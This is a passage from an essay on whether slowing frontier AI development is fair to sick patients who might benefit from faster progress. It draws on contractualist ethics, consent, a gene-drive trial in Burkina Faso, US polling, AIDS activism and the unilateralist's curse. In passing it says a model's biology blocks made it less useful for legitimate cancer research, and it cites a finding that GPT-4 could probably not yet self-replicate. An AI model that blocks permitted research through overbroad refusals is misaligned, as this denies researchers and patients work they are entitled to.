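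In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen proposes a compromise that counts both the harms people suffer and the risks they have to live under. On this view, people have some complaint against a company that risks their lives, even if no one is harmed.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on contractualism discusses two cases that suggest another compromise. A city might let ambulances speed, knowing that this will save five patients for every pedestrian killed. Many people would accept that policy but would not let a driver refuse to brake for a particular pedestrian in order to save the five patients on board. A cap on AI training resembles the ambulance policy, since nobody can identify the patients who will be worse off. Denying a particular patient a finished drug that works is more like refusing to brake. Supporters of a slowdown therefore have a reason to give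 patients any cure that AI has already found, even if they withhold the AI itself.

Contractualism gives little support to arguments that appeal to the vast number of future people. Curran, in *Longtermism and aggregation*, shows that reducing catastrophic risk typically does very little for any particular future person, so each has only a weak claim to it, however one judges those claims. If humanity dies out, there will be no future people to complain. Some philosophers regard that as a flaw in the theory, but a contractualist case for slowing AI still has to rest mainly on the danger to people alive now.

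### Risks to people who get nothing back

An Amish farmer called Jeb lives under a flight path. He never flies, wants nothing that planes deliver, and dies when debris falls on his farm. Unlike most people killed by cars, who have at least benefited from cars, Jeb faced the risk from planes without benefiting from them. He could have objected to that risk before anyone knew he would be the victim.

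Many people are in Jeb's position on AI. Some want nothing to do with it, while others would welcome a cure but live where no clinic could provide it. A failed launch would kill them too. Contractualists usually answer that Jeb gains from living in a society where people may pursue their own plans, even when those plans put others at a small risk. That answer works for flying, because the chance that a piece of an aeroplane will kill someone on the ground is tiny, but it would not work for a 1% chance of extinction, let alone 20%.

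A patient who will die before a slowdown makes the world any safer can make the same objection, because she bears a loss only for other people's benefit. Her objection to the young is in some ways stronger than Jeb's to the airline, because her loss may be far more likely. But the slowdown would take away her chance of rescue, whereas the launch could kill people. Anyone who thinks killing is worse than blocking a rescue should give somewhat more weight to the people the launch would endanger, while still counting the patient's loss.

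### Consent and the right to opt out

The driver in Häggström's story, who wants to jump the bridge as it opens, at least asks his passengers first. Exposing other people to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs, is called risk imposition, and permission can make it acceptable. For example, a surgeon may operate on a patient who agrees and was free to refuse.

Nobody could refuse superintelligence the way a patient can refuse treatment. Hansson (2006), in *Informed Consent Out of Context*, objects to applying the medical idea of informed consent to projects that affect whole populations. As Häggström reports his argument, a procedure that "leaves individuals without the right to opt out" should not be called informed consent. A vote may give a project legitimacy, but those who voted no must still live with it. People who use a chatbot have not consented either, since they agreed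 to use a product, not to the building of a superintelligence.

As Häggström concedes, a veto for every person would stop any large project. It would also prevent the world from either building superintelligence or forbidding it, because some people refuse to let companies race and some sick people refuse to wait for treatment. Flanigan makes the patients' case in *Respect Patients’ Choices to Self-Medicate* (Cato Unbound, 2017). People may agree to take dangerous drugs, she writes, but "they cannot consent to policies that cause them to suffer or die" while they wait for treatment.

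Companies are building advanced AI, and a government would have to use force, or the threat of it, to stop them. It would need to justify that to the companies and to anyone they might have saved. Advocates of caution may answer that not building is the default, so only the builders need permission. That would be true if no company had ever tried to make advanced AI. It would make no sense then to ask the sick to consent to going without it.

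The two refusals are still not quite equal. A patient has the right to accept the risk of a dangerous AI for herself, but not for her neighbours. So a refusal to be endangered counts for more than a refusal to wait, provided that the danger is real and the slowdown would reduce it. If a rule also delayed harmless medical software, the patients' refusal to wait would count in full against that part of the rule.

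### Four substitutes for everyone's permission

Since unanimous consent is impossible, people have proposed several substitutes, one of which is Häggström's collective consent. He asks for the support of a majority of the world's population, and for elections in which AI risk is a central issue that voters understand. In 2025 he saw neither. He would want this consent even if there were no danger of extinction, because successful AI would upend work and most of social life. A majority can give a decision authority, but it can also sacrifice a minority, and the gravely ill are always heavily outnumbered. A vote for a slowdown would be fairer to them if it came with some protection for their interests. It is also unclear which body could hold such a vote.

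Others appeal to hypothetical consent, meaning what people would agree to if they thought about it properly. Anomaly's reply to Flanigan relies on this. Everyone has reason to accept traffic laws in advance, because each person is sometimes the driver in a hurry and sometimes the pedestrian. But superintelligence would be launched only once, so an 85-year-old who loses from a slowdown that benefits young people would have no later chance to gain from one.

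People can also use hypothetical consent as an excuse to ignore what others actually say. Someone could use Bostrom's calculations to argue that people would accept a large risk if they understood their own interests. Häggström calls that a kind of paternalism, and objects to it when the risk is a high chance that everyone dies. The same objection applies to a campaigner who tells old people that they would choose to wait if they cared properly about their grandchildren.

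Imposing a risk may also be fair if the people harmed can be compensated. Drivers are allowed to put pedestrians at risk partly because they carry insurance and can be made to pay. Saeri and colleagues point out that the public relies on others to protect it from the dangers of aviation, medicine and nuclear power, much as it does with AI. Those industries have mandatory standards, enforcement and liability, while the equivalents for AI are new or missing. Such rules could help after a database breach or a hospital network crash, but they couldn't compensate anyone after human extinction.

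Some contractualists also struggle to explain why victims deserve compensation. If a risky practice was in a victim's interest beforehand, those who judge by people's prospects can tell his family that the rules were the best available for him, without offering anything more. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* treats this as a failure of the method, since most people think the victims of useful but risky practices are owed something. Likewise, even if a slowdown was justified, the people who gained by it would still owe something to the patients who died during it.

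Money can't compensate people who die waiting for a treatment, but it can help those who are still sick. By Javorsky's figures for 2026, a 1% levy on spending in the race to superintelligence would raise $5.4 billion, three-quarters of the US National Cancer Institute's annual budget. A government that slowed frontier AI could spend that much on trials, laboratories and specialised medical models. This wouldn't save everyone faster AI might have saved, but a campaigner who wants a slowdown and opposes any such spending is asking the sick to bear nearly all of the burden.

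The fourth substitute is a fair share of the benefits. People who must run the risk of a launch have a much weaker complaint if they will also get the medicine, and someone who would get nothing should not accept any risk. Companies that want to move fast could therefore commit, before they launch, to sharing cures widely. Such promises are easy to break, as poor countries found when rich ones bought up most of the early Covid-19 vaccines. A commitment would be more reliable if companies set aside money, factories and licences in advance.

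### Gene drives against malaria

Häggström regards geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the Earth's climate, as the closest parallel to superintelligence in the literature on consent. Gene drives are a smaller-scale parallel, but scientists have actually had to ask people's permission to work on them.

An animal normally passes a given copy of a gene to about half its offspring. A gene drive is a piece of DNA that copies itself so that nearly all offspring inherit it, which lets it spread through a wild population even if it harms the animals that carry it. In 2018 researchers at Imperial College London reported a drive that makes female malaria mosquitoes sterile. It wiped out caged populations within 7 to 11 generations.

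Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them African children under five, and roughly 16,000 of the deaths are in Burkina Faso. If a gene drive were used to alter the mosquitoes that spread malaria, the people living among them would largely be those whose children the disease now kills. This makes a gene drive easier to justify to each person than superintelligence, whose dangers would reach everyone but whose benefits might not.

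Target Malaria, a research group led from Imperial and funded mainly by the Gates Foundation, planned to release sterile male mosquitoes first, then males that father mostly sons, and only later mosquitoes with a gene drive. In Burkina Faso, its staff asked for individual consent from people who took part in studies or let researchers into their homes. No household could keep released mosquitoes out, so for a release they sought the agreement of the community instead. They held meetings, put on plays, worked out how to explain genetics in the local language and set up a way for villagers to complain.

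The village of Bana agreed through its representatives, the national biosafety agency approved, and in July 2019 the team released several thousand sterile male mosquitoes. The insects carried no gene drive, and nobody expected them to reduce malaria. The villagers had accepted a small risk for knowledge that might help them years later.

Critics did not think this was enough. In 2018, ETC Group, which campaigns against such technologies, released a film in which local people said the project had not properly informed or consulted them. The same year, the countries in the UN Convention on Biological Diversity agreed that organisations planning a gene drive release should, where appropriate, seek the consent or approval of the communities it might affect, but they didn't specify how large a community is or who speaks for it.

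On August 11, 2025, Target Malaria released its second kind of mosquito near another village, Souroukoudingan, again with official approval and without a gene drive. Within two weeks the military government suspended all the project's work in Burkina Faso and ordered its modified mosquitoes destroyed. Campaigners had attacked the project over its risks and foreign funding. The government, which was unelected and had taken power in a 2022 coup, thus overruled the villagers who had agreed.

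Target Malaria did far more to get permission than any AI company has, but it still had no agreement that everyone recognised. By Hansson's standard, the villagers never gave informed consent, because those who disagreed could not opt out. One village's agreement would be even less sufficient for a real gene drive. Researchers working in Mali reported in 2019 that malaria mosquitoes can travel hundreds of kilometres on high winds at night, so a drive released in Bana could reach people in several other countries.

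The government may also have blocked a rescue. If the research would have led to a working gene drive, children will die of malaria because the research stopped or moved elsewhere. But the drive was still years from use, and nobody yet knows how many children will die as a result, if any.

The staged approach did succeed in keeping the early steps reversible. Sterile males die within weeks and leave no descendants, so the people of Bana could have changed their minds after the first release with little lasting effect. Burkina Faso was able to halt the project in 2025 for a similar reason. If the mosquitoes had carried a gene drive that was already spreading, an order to destroy the laboratory's stock would have come too late to stop it.

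### When a mistake can't be undone

Supporters of a slowdown often argue that it is the safer mistake, because a government can end a pause but nobody can reverse extinction. Critics answer that death is just as final for a patient who misses a cure. Both are right, because humanity can resume AI development after a pause, but doing so won't bring back the people who died during it.

The irreversibility of a harm is a reason to forbid a risk only if the harm is likely enough to worry about. Häggström notes that even crossing a street carries a minuscule chance of setting off a global catastrophe, since a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start the First World War. He would not object to a new AI model if its chance of ending civilisation were that small.

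Whether people can reverse a mistake matters for fairness, as well as how many people it kills. People can withdraw their consent to a pause in AI development. Patients can protest against it, win exemptions and vote out the politicians who support it. If the danger turns out to be exaggerated, the survivors can restart the work. But if a launch goes fatally wrong, nobody will be left to object, be compensated or learn from the mistake. A government that can't get everyone's permission can therefore more easily justify a policy that people can still reject later.

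That excuse holds only while the policy can be reversed. A two-year pause that lapses unless legislators renew it requires its supporters to defend it again by a set date, unlike a permanent treaty. A pause that drives away investors for fifteen years may be impossible to undo in time for anyone who is now old. Similarly, a company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, but it can't recall one that people have already downloaded. It should therefore need much wider agreement to release a dangerous model for download than to offer the same model as a service.

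## Who wants AI slowed and who wants it faster

The charge assumes that the people who urge a slowdown would suffer little from waiting. If that is true of supporters generally, rich people should want slower AI more often than poor people, and healthy people more often than sick ones. Pollsters have often asked Americans about the pace of AI, but they seldom report the answers by income, and never by health in the polls discussed here.

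### What Americans think of the pace

In late September 2026, the polling centre AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 US adults from a randomly recruited panel. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of them thought AI in the United States was developing too fast and 8% too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026) gives similar figures, as do polls by YouGov (2026) and Blue Rose Research (2026).

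| Poll | When | Too fast | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Rose Research | January 2026 | 57% | 2% |
| Pew Research Center | February 2026 | 63% | 2% |
| YouGov | May 2026 | 71% | 2% |
| AP-NORC | September 2026 | 64% | 8% |

Answers to broader questions about AI give the same impression. Roser (2026) compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* and found more critics than enthusiasts in all of them. The size of the gap depends on the wording. When Pew surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026 and offered a middle answer, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle. In a Quinnipiac telephone survey of 1,397 adults in March, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good and 34% expected more good than harm.

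Roser left out polls of people who sign up to answer surveys, because these polls can be badly misleading. In one, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but when Pew asked a random sample the same question, only 3% did. YouGov relies on a panel of volunteers, so its figures deserve less weight than AP-NORC's or Pew's.

### Income, age and health

The limited evidence on income doesn't suggest that poorer Americans are impatient for AI. In YouGov's May poll, 56% of people with incomes under $50,000 were worried about AI's effect on jobs, compared with 47% of those with higher incomes, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). People who live on wages have more to fear from automation than people who live on investments. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota quoted in Fortune's *64% of Americans think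 AI is moving too fast* (2026), imagines self-driving trucks on the motorway all day and night. But these figures don't show how opinion on AI's pace varies with income, because people can worry about their jobs without wanting AI slowed.

The polls conflict on age. If Bostrom is right about people's interests, older people should favor speed more than younger people do. AP-NORC's poll fits this, since people under 30 were more concerned than people over 60. But in YouGov's May poll, 79% of people aged 65 or over said AI was moving too fast, compared with 71% of all adults. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* also reports more concern about the pace among voters over 65 than among those under 30.

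Young people may have changed their minds during the year. Gallup (2026) found that Americans had become less positive about AI, especially young adults. YouGov's volunteers may also differ from other people their age. Either way, YouGov found in its next poll, which ended on June 1, that a majority of every age group thought AI was moving too quickly. Older people may be less worried than younger people, but there is no sign that most of them want AI to go faster.

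Support for a slower pace can't be confined to healthy people. According to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, about 76% of US adults had at least one chronic condition in 2023, such as diabetes, heart disease, high blood pressure or depression. AP-NORC found that 64% of adults think AI is moving too fast. Even if that included all of the 24% without a chronic condition, the other 40 percentage points would have to come from the 76% with one, so about half of that group would think AI is moving too fast.

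The same method yields almost no information about dying people, whom the charge mostly concerns. A little over 1% of American adults die each year, so about 25 of AP-NORC's respondents would be in their last year of life. The actual number is probably lower, because very ill people are less likely to answer a pollster. Even if all 25 wanted AI to go faster, they would add only about one percentage point to the 8% who said it was too slow, so a poll of the whole population could easily miss a strong demand for speed among them.

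### Rich countries and poor ones

Differences between countries give the charge more support. In a 2026 Ipsos survey of 32 countries, people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America were more nervous. Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). It coined the phrase "Paradox of the Worried West" because wealthy countries with many daily users tended to be more fearful (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*).

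This pattern doesn't show that poor people want AI to move faster. Ipsos does most of its international polling online, and warns that its respondents in countries such as Brazil, India and Indonesia are more urban, educated and affluent than the population. The excitement it finds there may therefore come largely from people who are already well off. Online polls also can't reach people without internet access, and a villager without electricity may have no opinion about frontier AI.

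People can also be excited about AI without wanting it to develop faster. Someone in Jakarta who likes using a chatbot for homework might be content with the one she has, and many Americans who use AI every day still think it is developing too fast. Supporters of a slowdown shouldn't use American polls to claim that they speak for the world, but their critics have no comparable poll showing that people in poor countries want AI to develop faster.

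### Worry and considered choice

People who tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast might be thinking of extinction, job losses, data centres or having to use their bank's chatbot. Many also want safer AI without believing that AI will end humanity, and *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) makes this distinction. The 64% therefore do not all support a pause in frontier training.

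None of these questions asked people to give anything up. When Fox News asked voters to choose in December 2025, eight in ten preferred a careful approach that would manage the risks, and two in ten preferred rapid advancement (Balara 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). But Fox News gave staying ahead of countries like China as the reason for rapid advancement. More people might have chosen it if the reason had been curing cancer sooner.

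In early 2026, 57% of the 1,330 adults surveyed in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research over the next ten years, and 16% expected a negative one. If that 57% and AP-NORC's 64% are both accurate, at least a fifth of Americans expect AI to help medical research and also think it is developing too fast. They may have weighed these views against each other or never considered them together.

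What people say they want can also differ from their interests in Bostrom's sense. An 80-year-old might want AI slowed because she expects no useful treatment in her lifetime, because she cares more about her grandchildren than about what she knows she would gain from faster AI, or because she dislikes change. Only the first reason could be a mistake about her own prospects, and nobody should correct the second for her.

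Many people also doubt that they would share in AI's benefits, which makes their caution more rational. YouGov found in May that a majority of every age group thought AI was unlikely to bring economic gains for everyone.

Researchers know how to ask better questions. In 2015 the FDA approved an implanted weight-loss device that had missed the main target in its trial. The evidence it considered included a survey in which hundreds of obese people chose repeatedly between imaginary devices with different risks and amounts of weight loss. Economists could use those choices to work out how much risk people would accept for each kilogram lost. A similar survey could ask people to choose between a cure in eight years with a 10% risk of catastrophe and a cure in ten years with an 8% risk. If it included enough cancer patients, it could test the fourth premise directly.

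### The researcher who would rather wait

Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, is a clear exception to the idea that people who want AI slowed are healthy. In June 2026 she published *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* in The Atlantic. At 20 she had learned that she carried a mutation that gave her a very high risk of breast, ovarian and other cancers. Around then she met Dario Amodei, a Stanford researcher who shared her dream of using AI to detect cancer. He advised her on entering the field, helped her prepare for the scholarship that paid for her doctorate, and warned her about cancer-screening companies that exaggerated what they could do.

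Amodei has since predicted that superhuman AI might cut cancer deaths by 95%. Pierson, now 35, has good reason to hope he is right, because she carries a mutation that raises her risk of breast cancer. By 40, carriers have a one-in-four risk of the disease, twice the average woman's lifetime risk. Her mother, who has the same mutation, was diagnosed with it at 45. A few weeks before the essay appeared, surgeons removed Pierson's ovaries, which brought on immediate menopause and left her unable to conceive naturally. Yet she admits to hoping that GPT-6, OpenAI's next big model, would disappoint.

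Her first reason is that she doesn't expect AI to cure cancer soon. AI does best where it can generate endless data, experiment freely and see exactly what happened, as in chess, mathematics and coding. Data about cancer are limited and come from slow experiments and trials, and doctors can't ethically experiment on patients at will. Most of the AI experts in a survey she advised on also expect slower progress than the heads of AI companies do. AI's proofs in the autumn of 2026 are consistent with her view, since mathematics is one of the fields where she would expect AI to do well.

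She also thinks scientists have yet to make full use of the AI they already have. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, won its creators a Nobel Prize but has not yet transformed drug development. Some programs read medical images as well as radiologists. Her doctoral students, who used to write code to analyse medical data, now describe their ideas in plain English and AI writes the code.

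Pierson would welcome more powerful AI if a cancer cure were its only result. She objects to rushing it because the same systems will change much else, and institutions aren't ready. Her example is Claude Fable 5, whose biology blocks made it less useful for cancer research than its weaker predecessors. A couple of days after its release, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic shut it down completely for a time. According to AI Brief's *AI professor argues cancer promise does not justify rushing frontier AI* (2026), she would wait longer for medical gains if that gave society time to deal with AI's effects on work, inequality, surveillance and war.

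Pierson's example disproves the claim that only healthy people want AI slowed, but she can't speak for the dying. Critics can object that she may risk her own health but not other people's, since a slowdown would make every cancer patient wait, including those who would choose differently. She also learned of her mutation early and could have preventive surgery, which greatly reduces the risk of ovarian cancer. At 35, with decades of life to lose, she is more like the young people who gain from caution than like the patient with two years left.

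Emilia Javorsky, the physician who doubts that superintelligence would cure cancer, doesn't fit the picture either. Her father died of the disease.

### Patients who want to go faster

Other patients have drawn the opposite conclusion from their illnesses. The man whose objection on Twitter prompted Piper's essay spoke for people who would not live to see a moratorium end. Jake Seliger, an American writer with cancer of the tongue, made a similar case in 2023. He wrote that he was dying while treatments that might save him were stuck in trials, and that regulators should let people in his position take the risk. He died the following year, at 40. He was writing about the FDA, not an AI slowdown, but his argument applies to any rule that delays medicine. Even a two-year delay, which a healthy person might consider modest, was longer than he had left to live.

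A dying patient could answer each of Pierson's arguments. Pierson doubts that AI will produce a cure soon, but a patient with no other hope might reasonably care about a 5% chance. Pierson also worries about jobs and inequality, but those are mostly problems for people who will be alive in ten years. And she praises existing AI, but it hasn't cured the patient. The patient's position is coherent, and it needn't be selfish, since many others will get the same diagnosis next year.

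AIDS activists are the best example of patients who organised to demand speed. In October 1988, more than a thousand people demonstrated outside the FDA's headquarters for faster access to experimental drugs. The activists knew things about living and dying with the disease that officials, most of whom had never faced it, had overlooked. Later that month the FDA announced quicker procedures for drugs against life-threatening illnesses.

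A few years later the activists disagreed about speed. In 1993 a large trial found that starting AZT, the first approved HIV drug, before symptoms appeared did not help people live longer. The next year the Treatment Action Group, founded by veterans of the 1988 protests, asked the FDA to require a bigger trial before approving saquinavir, the first of a new class of HIV drugs. Other activists were furious that people with AIDS were asking for delay. The FDA approved saquinavir in December 1995 without the bigger trial.

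Both sides had a point. The new class of drugs saved a great many lives in combination with older ones, but the body absorbed the first version of saquinavir poorly, so it was weaker than patients had hoped. People with the same fatal disease, and often the same friends, had reached opposite conclusions because they disagreed about the evidence, so nobody could have inferred what patients wanted from their illness alone.

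Patients who want faster progress may also want it in a kind of AI that most slowdowns wouldn't affect. David Fajgenbaum, a physician, nearly died several times of Castleman disease, a rare immune disorder, before he found that an old transplant drug kept it under control. He then co-founded Every Cure, which uses AI to search existing drugs for new uses. He is impatient for progress, but a cap on the largest training runs wouldn't necessarily slow his work.

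### Who profits from speed and who from caution

The people who most often promise cures from AI tend to have money in it. Demsas (2026), in *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?*, lists such promises from executives including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Andreessen co-founded Andreessen Horowitz (Stratechery, *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*), a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI companies. Huang's company sells AI chips, and Barnett's start-up aims to automate work. Dismissing the advocates of caution because they are wealthy and comfortable would mean dismissing most of these people too.

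Advocates of caution have interests as well. Yudkowsky and Soares sell a book, and campaign groups need donors. The charge that the movement is wealthy is fairest against those donors. Vitalik Buterin, who created Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who co-founded the institute, funds campaigns for caution but also stands to profit from AI progress, because he led Anthropic's first large round of investment.

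Staff at AI companies seem more credible when they support a slowdown because it might cost them money, as many are paid partly in shares. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, notes that the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* include the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called racing ahead at all costs "absurd" given the stakes, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

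The strength of this evidence depends on what kind of slowdown the signers want. Suppose an engineer holds $10 million in shares and her company pauses alone. If its rivals overtake it and the shares fall by half, she loses $5 million. But if governments hold every company to the same pace, a company that is already ahead stays ahead, and her shares may keep most of their value. The signers want a slowdown that applies to every company, and for now they ask only for the means to bring it about, so signing has cost them little so far.

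When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. His refusal is good evidence that he was sincere about the risks of AI, though he could still be wrong about them.

### Motives and arguments

Messer (2026) writes in *The death of humanity*, an opinion piece in Fortune, that everyone who says AI will end humanity "is selling you something". Messer co-founded Collective[i], which sells AI to sales teams, so if a commercial motive were enough to refute a claim, it would also refute his.

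An advocate's motives matter most when other people have to take the advocate's word. Amodei's forecast of rapid cures rests largely on his judgement, and he runs a company that benefits if investors believe it, which is a reason to discount it somewhat and look for forecasters with less at stake. The same goes for a safety campaigner's private estimate that the risk of extinction is 50%. Motives matter much less when anyone can check the reasoning. Bostrom's formula for the break-even risk is equally valid whatever his motives, and a critic found the error in his table by redoing the calculation.

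An advocate's circumstances can also explain what an argument leaves out. The people who made decisions for the hospital patients over 80, for example, underestimated how much the patients valued their remaining time. Healthy people who design a slowdown could easily undervalue a sick person's last two years in the same way. Investors who have never lost a job to a machine may be just as wrong about how much a truck driver fears losing one.

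The way to fix such mistakes is to ask the people concerned and correct the estimate, rather than dismiss the argument because of who made it.

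## Who has the standing to decide

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public and offered it to about 50 partners. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, accepts that this may have been the responsible course, but objects that a single company made such a consequential decision without public debate or accountability.

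A company may make a better decision about the pace of AI than an elected government and still have no right to make it. Even if the benefits of slowing or speeding AI clearly exceed the costs, whoever makes that choice for everyone else needs the standing to do so.

### Four tests of authority

The most democratic standard gives everyone a decision affects a say in it. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, imagine a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but would bear her share of the risk. They argue that letting people take part in political decisions brings in more information, makes more interests count, and may be good in itself. They add that a superintelligence might one day know more than all the voters together and predict what each of them wants, but nobody can rely on that when deciding whether to build one.

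The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey have argued that power over a decision should be proportional to what people have at stake, rather than equal, which is why a tenant has more say over her kitchen than her neighbours do. This principle is hard to apply to AI because whoever chooses how to measure stakes also partly decides the outcome. A cancer patient may have the most to lose from a delay, while a healthy child has the most years to lose in a catastrophe.

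Decision-makers should also be accountable, meaning that others can demand explanations, punish misconduct and remove them from power. Accountability usually comes after a mistake, but when a mistake could cause extinction, it has to come before a launch, through inspections, published test results and the power to block the launch.

The last test is competence. The philosopher Jason Brennan argues that people have a right not to live under high-stakes decisions that others make ignorantly or carelessly. Few voters can tell whether a safety test is sound. But the philosopher David Estlund has a good reply to experts who want to rule: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A surgeon knows far more than her patient, yet the patient decides whether to have the operation. Likewise, scientists' expertise is a strong reason to let them estimate a risk, but it gives them only a weak claim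 to decide how much of that risk other people should take.

### When the most optimistic actor decides

In 1859 many Australian landowners could have imported wild rabbits. Thomas Austin, who thought a few could do little harm, imported some, and the rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use the case to illustrate a general problem: when any one of several actors can proceed alone, the most optimistic one decides for all of them.

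Their model makes this precise. Suppose that launching a certain AI would do harm, with a true value of −1, and that each company's estimate of the value contains a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Any one company then has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking that the launch would do good. If *N* companies judge independently and each acts on its own judgement, the chance that at least one launches is

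> 1 − (1 − 0.16)<sup>*N*</sup>

| Companies able to launch | Chance that at least one wrongly does so |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

If five companies voted and accepted the majority's decision, the chance would be only 3%. All the companies in the model want what is best for everyone and none is reckless, but they disagree about what is best.

Real companies also profit from being first, and even those most afraid of a catastrophe may not hold back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which the developers who worry most about disaster have the most reason to race, if they believe their own safety work is better than their rival's.

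The same arithmetic applies to vetoes. If a beneficial launch has a true value of +1 and any of five countries can block it, at least one will wrongly do so 58% of the time. When that happens, the most pessimistic country decides for everyone, and patients go without a cure.

A voluntary slowdown is vulnerable to both problems because a single leading developer can undermine it by refusing to join. Without binding rules, the most optimistic developer therefore largely determines how fast the others move.

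Inaction is also a decision. If Congress never votes on a bill to slow AI, the companies building it set the pace for the whole country, and if a regulator never rules on a safe model, patients have to do without it. In both cases, the people affected can ask what gave others the right to choose for them.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* disputes that lone action is a problem. Bostrom and colleagues discuss the strongest evidence for that view, which is that dissidents have often been right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them would presumably have voted against doing so. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember lone actors' successes better than their failures, and that a wider electorate might have backed Ellsberg. Decisions about AI also differ in scale from a leak, which a country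 can survive even if it turns out to be a mistake.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* raises the subtler objection that sensible actors would allow for the problem. Bostrom and colleagues accept this in principle. In a version of their model where initiatives are as likely to be good as bad, an actor who is the only one able to proceed should do so if it estimates the initiative's value to be above zero. If four actors could proceed, each should wait for an estimate above 1. But this works only if they all know how many others could act and all correct for it, and a company that expects to make billions from a launch has a strong incentive to skip the correction.

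### The Trinity test

Physicists accepted a risk on everyone's behalf in the first nuclear test, known as Trinity. They had known of the risk since 1942, when Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon did calculations that convinced him this could not happen. According to a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, would have stopped the work if the chance had been more than about three in a million. With 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that limit would have allowed about 7,000 expected deaths.

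The report Häggström quotes, which calls for further work, is dated 1946, so the decision to go ahead in July 1945 must have rested on earlier calculations. He sees a parallel in OpenAI's 2023 release of GPT-4. The company wrote that the model probably couldn't yet copy itself and gather resources, but that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks".

The Manhattan Project physicists did well on competence and very badly on the other tests. Hardly anyone in Congress knew what the project was for, and the public knew nothing. Secrecy had a justification while Germany might have been building a bomb, but Germany surrendered two months before the first bomb was tested. AI companies don't have that justification, since they announce their plans to investors.

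The organisers also overlooked the danger to people living near the test, which shows that experts can be right about the physics and still neglect people who are not represented among them. Fallout reached ranches and villages in New Mexico, and nobody had warned the residents. Congress made them eligible for compensation only in 2025, 80 years later.

Compton's limit is also far stricter than any limit AI developers have adopted. Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance that things go catastrophically wrong is more than 30,000 times as high. His estimate covers many years and includes outcomes short of extinction, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but those differences explain only part of the gap.

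### AI companies

The companies that build frontier models know more about them than any outsider does, so they have the best claim to competence, though OpenAI's slowness to notice the Medicare breach weakens that claim. The companies' accountability depends largely on who controls them.

Public shareholders have almost no control over Anthropic, as Fortune reported in October 2026. A trust elects most of the board, and its trustees may not directly own the company's stock. The seven founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on almost everything else. At OpenAI, a non-profit foundation has appointed the directors of the business since a reorganisation in October 2025. Both structures can protect a cautious decision from investors who want quick returns. But neither a cancer patient nor the girl in Azerbaijan can vote on who holds this power.

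Altman said in 2016 that OpenAI was planning to let "wide swaths of the world" elect representatives to a governance board. *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, an opinion piece in Truthdig, points out that this never happened and that OpenAI's board consists mainly of current and former executives. Its claim that OpenAI and Anthropic have never asked the public what it wants goes a little too far. In 2023 Anthropic had about 1,000 Americans help write principles for a chatbot, and OpenAI paid ten teams to try out ways of consulting the public. But those exercises concerned how AI should behave, not how fast companies should build it.

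A vote among the companies would at least stop the most optimistic from deciding alone. But Bostrom and colleagues argue that such votes leave out many sceptics, because people who think an initiative is a bad idea tend not to acquire the means to carry it out. A vote among frontier developers would exclude every scientist who chose not to build frontier AI because it seemed too dangerous.

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis proposed a standards body for frontier AI like FINRA, the organisation that Wall Street firms fund to police themselves. Stanger calls the plan far better than improvised decisions but doubts that it would work, because a company that creates its own overseer also decides what the overseer may review. Facebook, for example, funded an Oversight Board with more than $200 million and then rewrote its rules on speech in January 2025 without consulting it. The comparison is a little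 unfair to Hassabis, since a government agency supervises FINRA and has to approve its rules. An AI body with the same kind of supervisor would be much harder to ignore than Facebook's board.

### National governments

A government can bind every company on its territory, and if it is elected, voters can remove it. In September 2026 a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Common Cause asked the Senate to have government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards. The coalition also called for mandatory independent audits in its letter, which the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation published (ARI, 2026).

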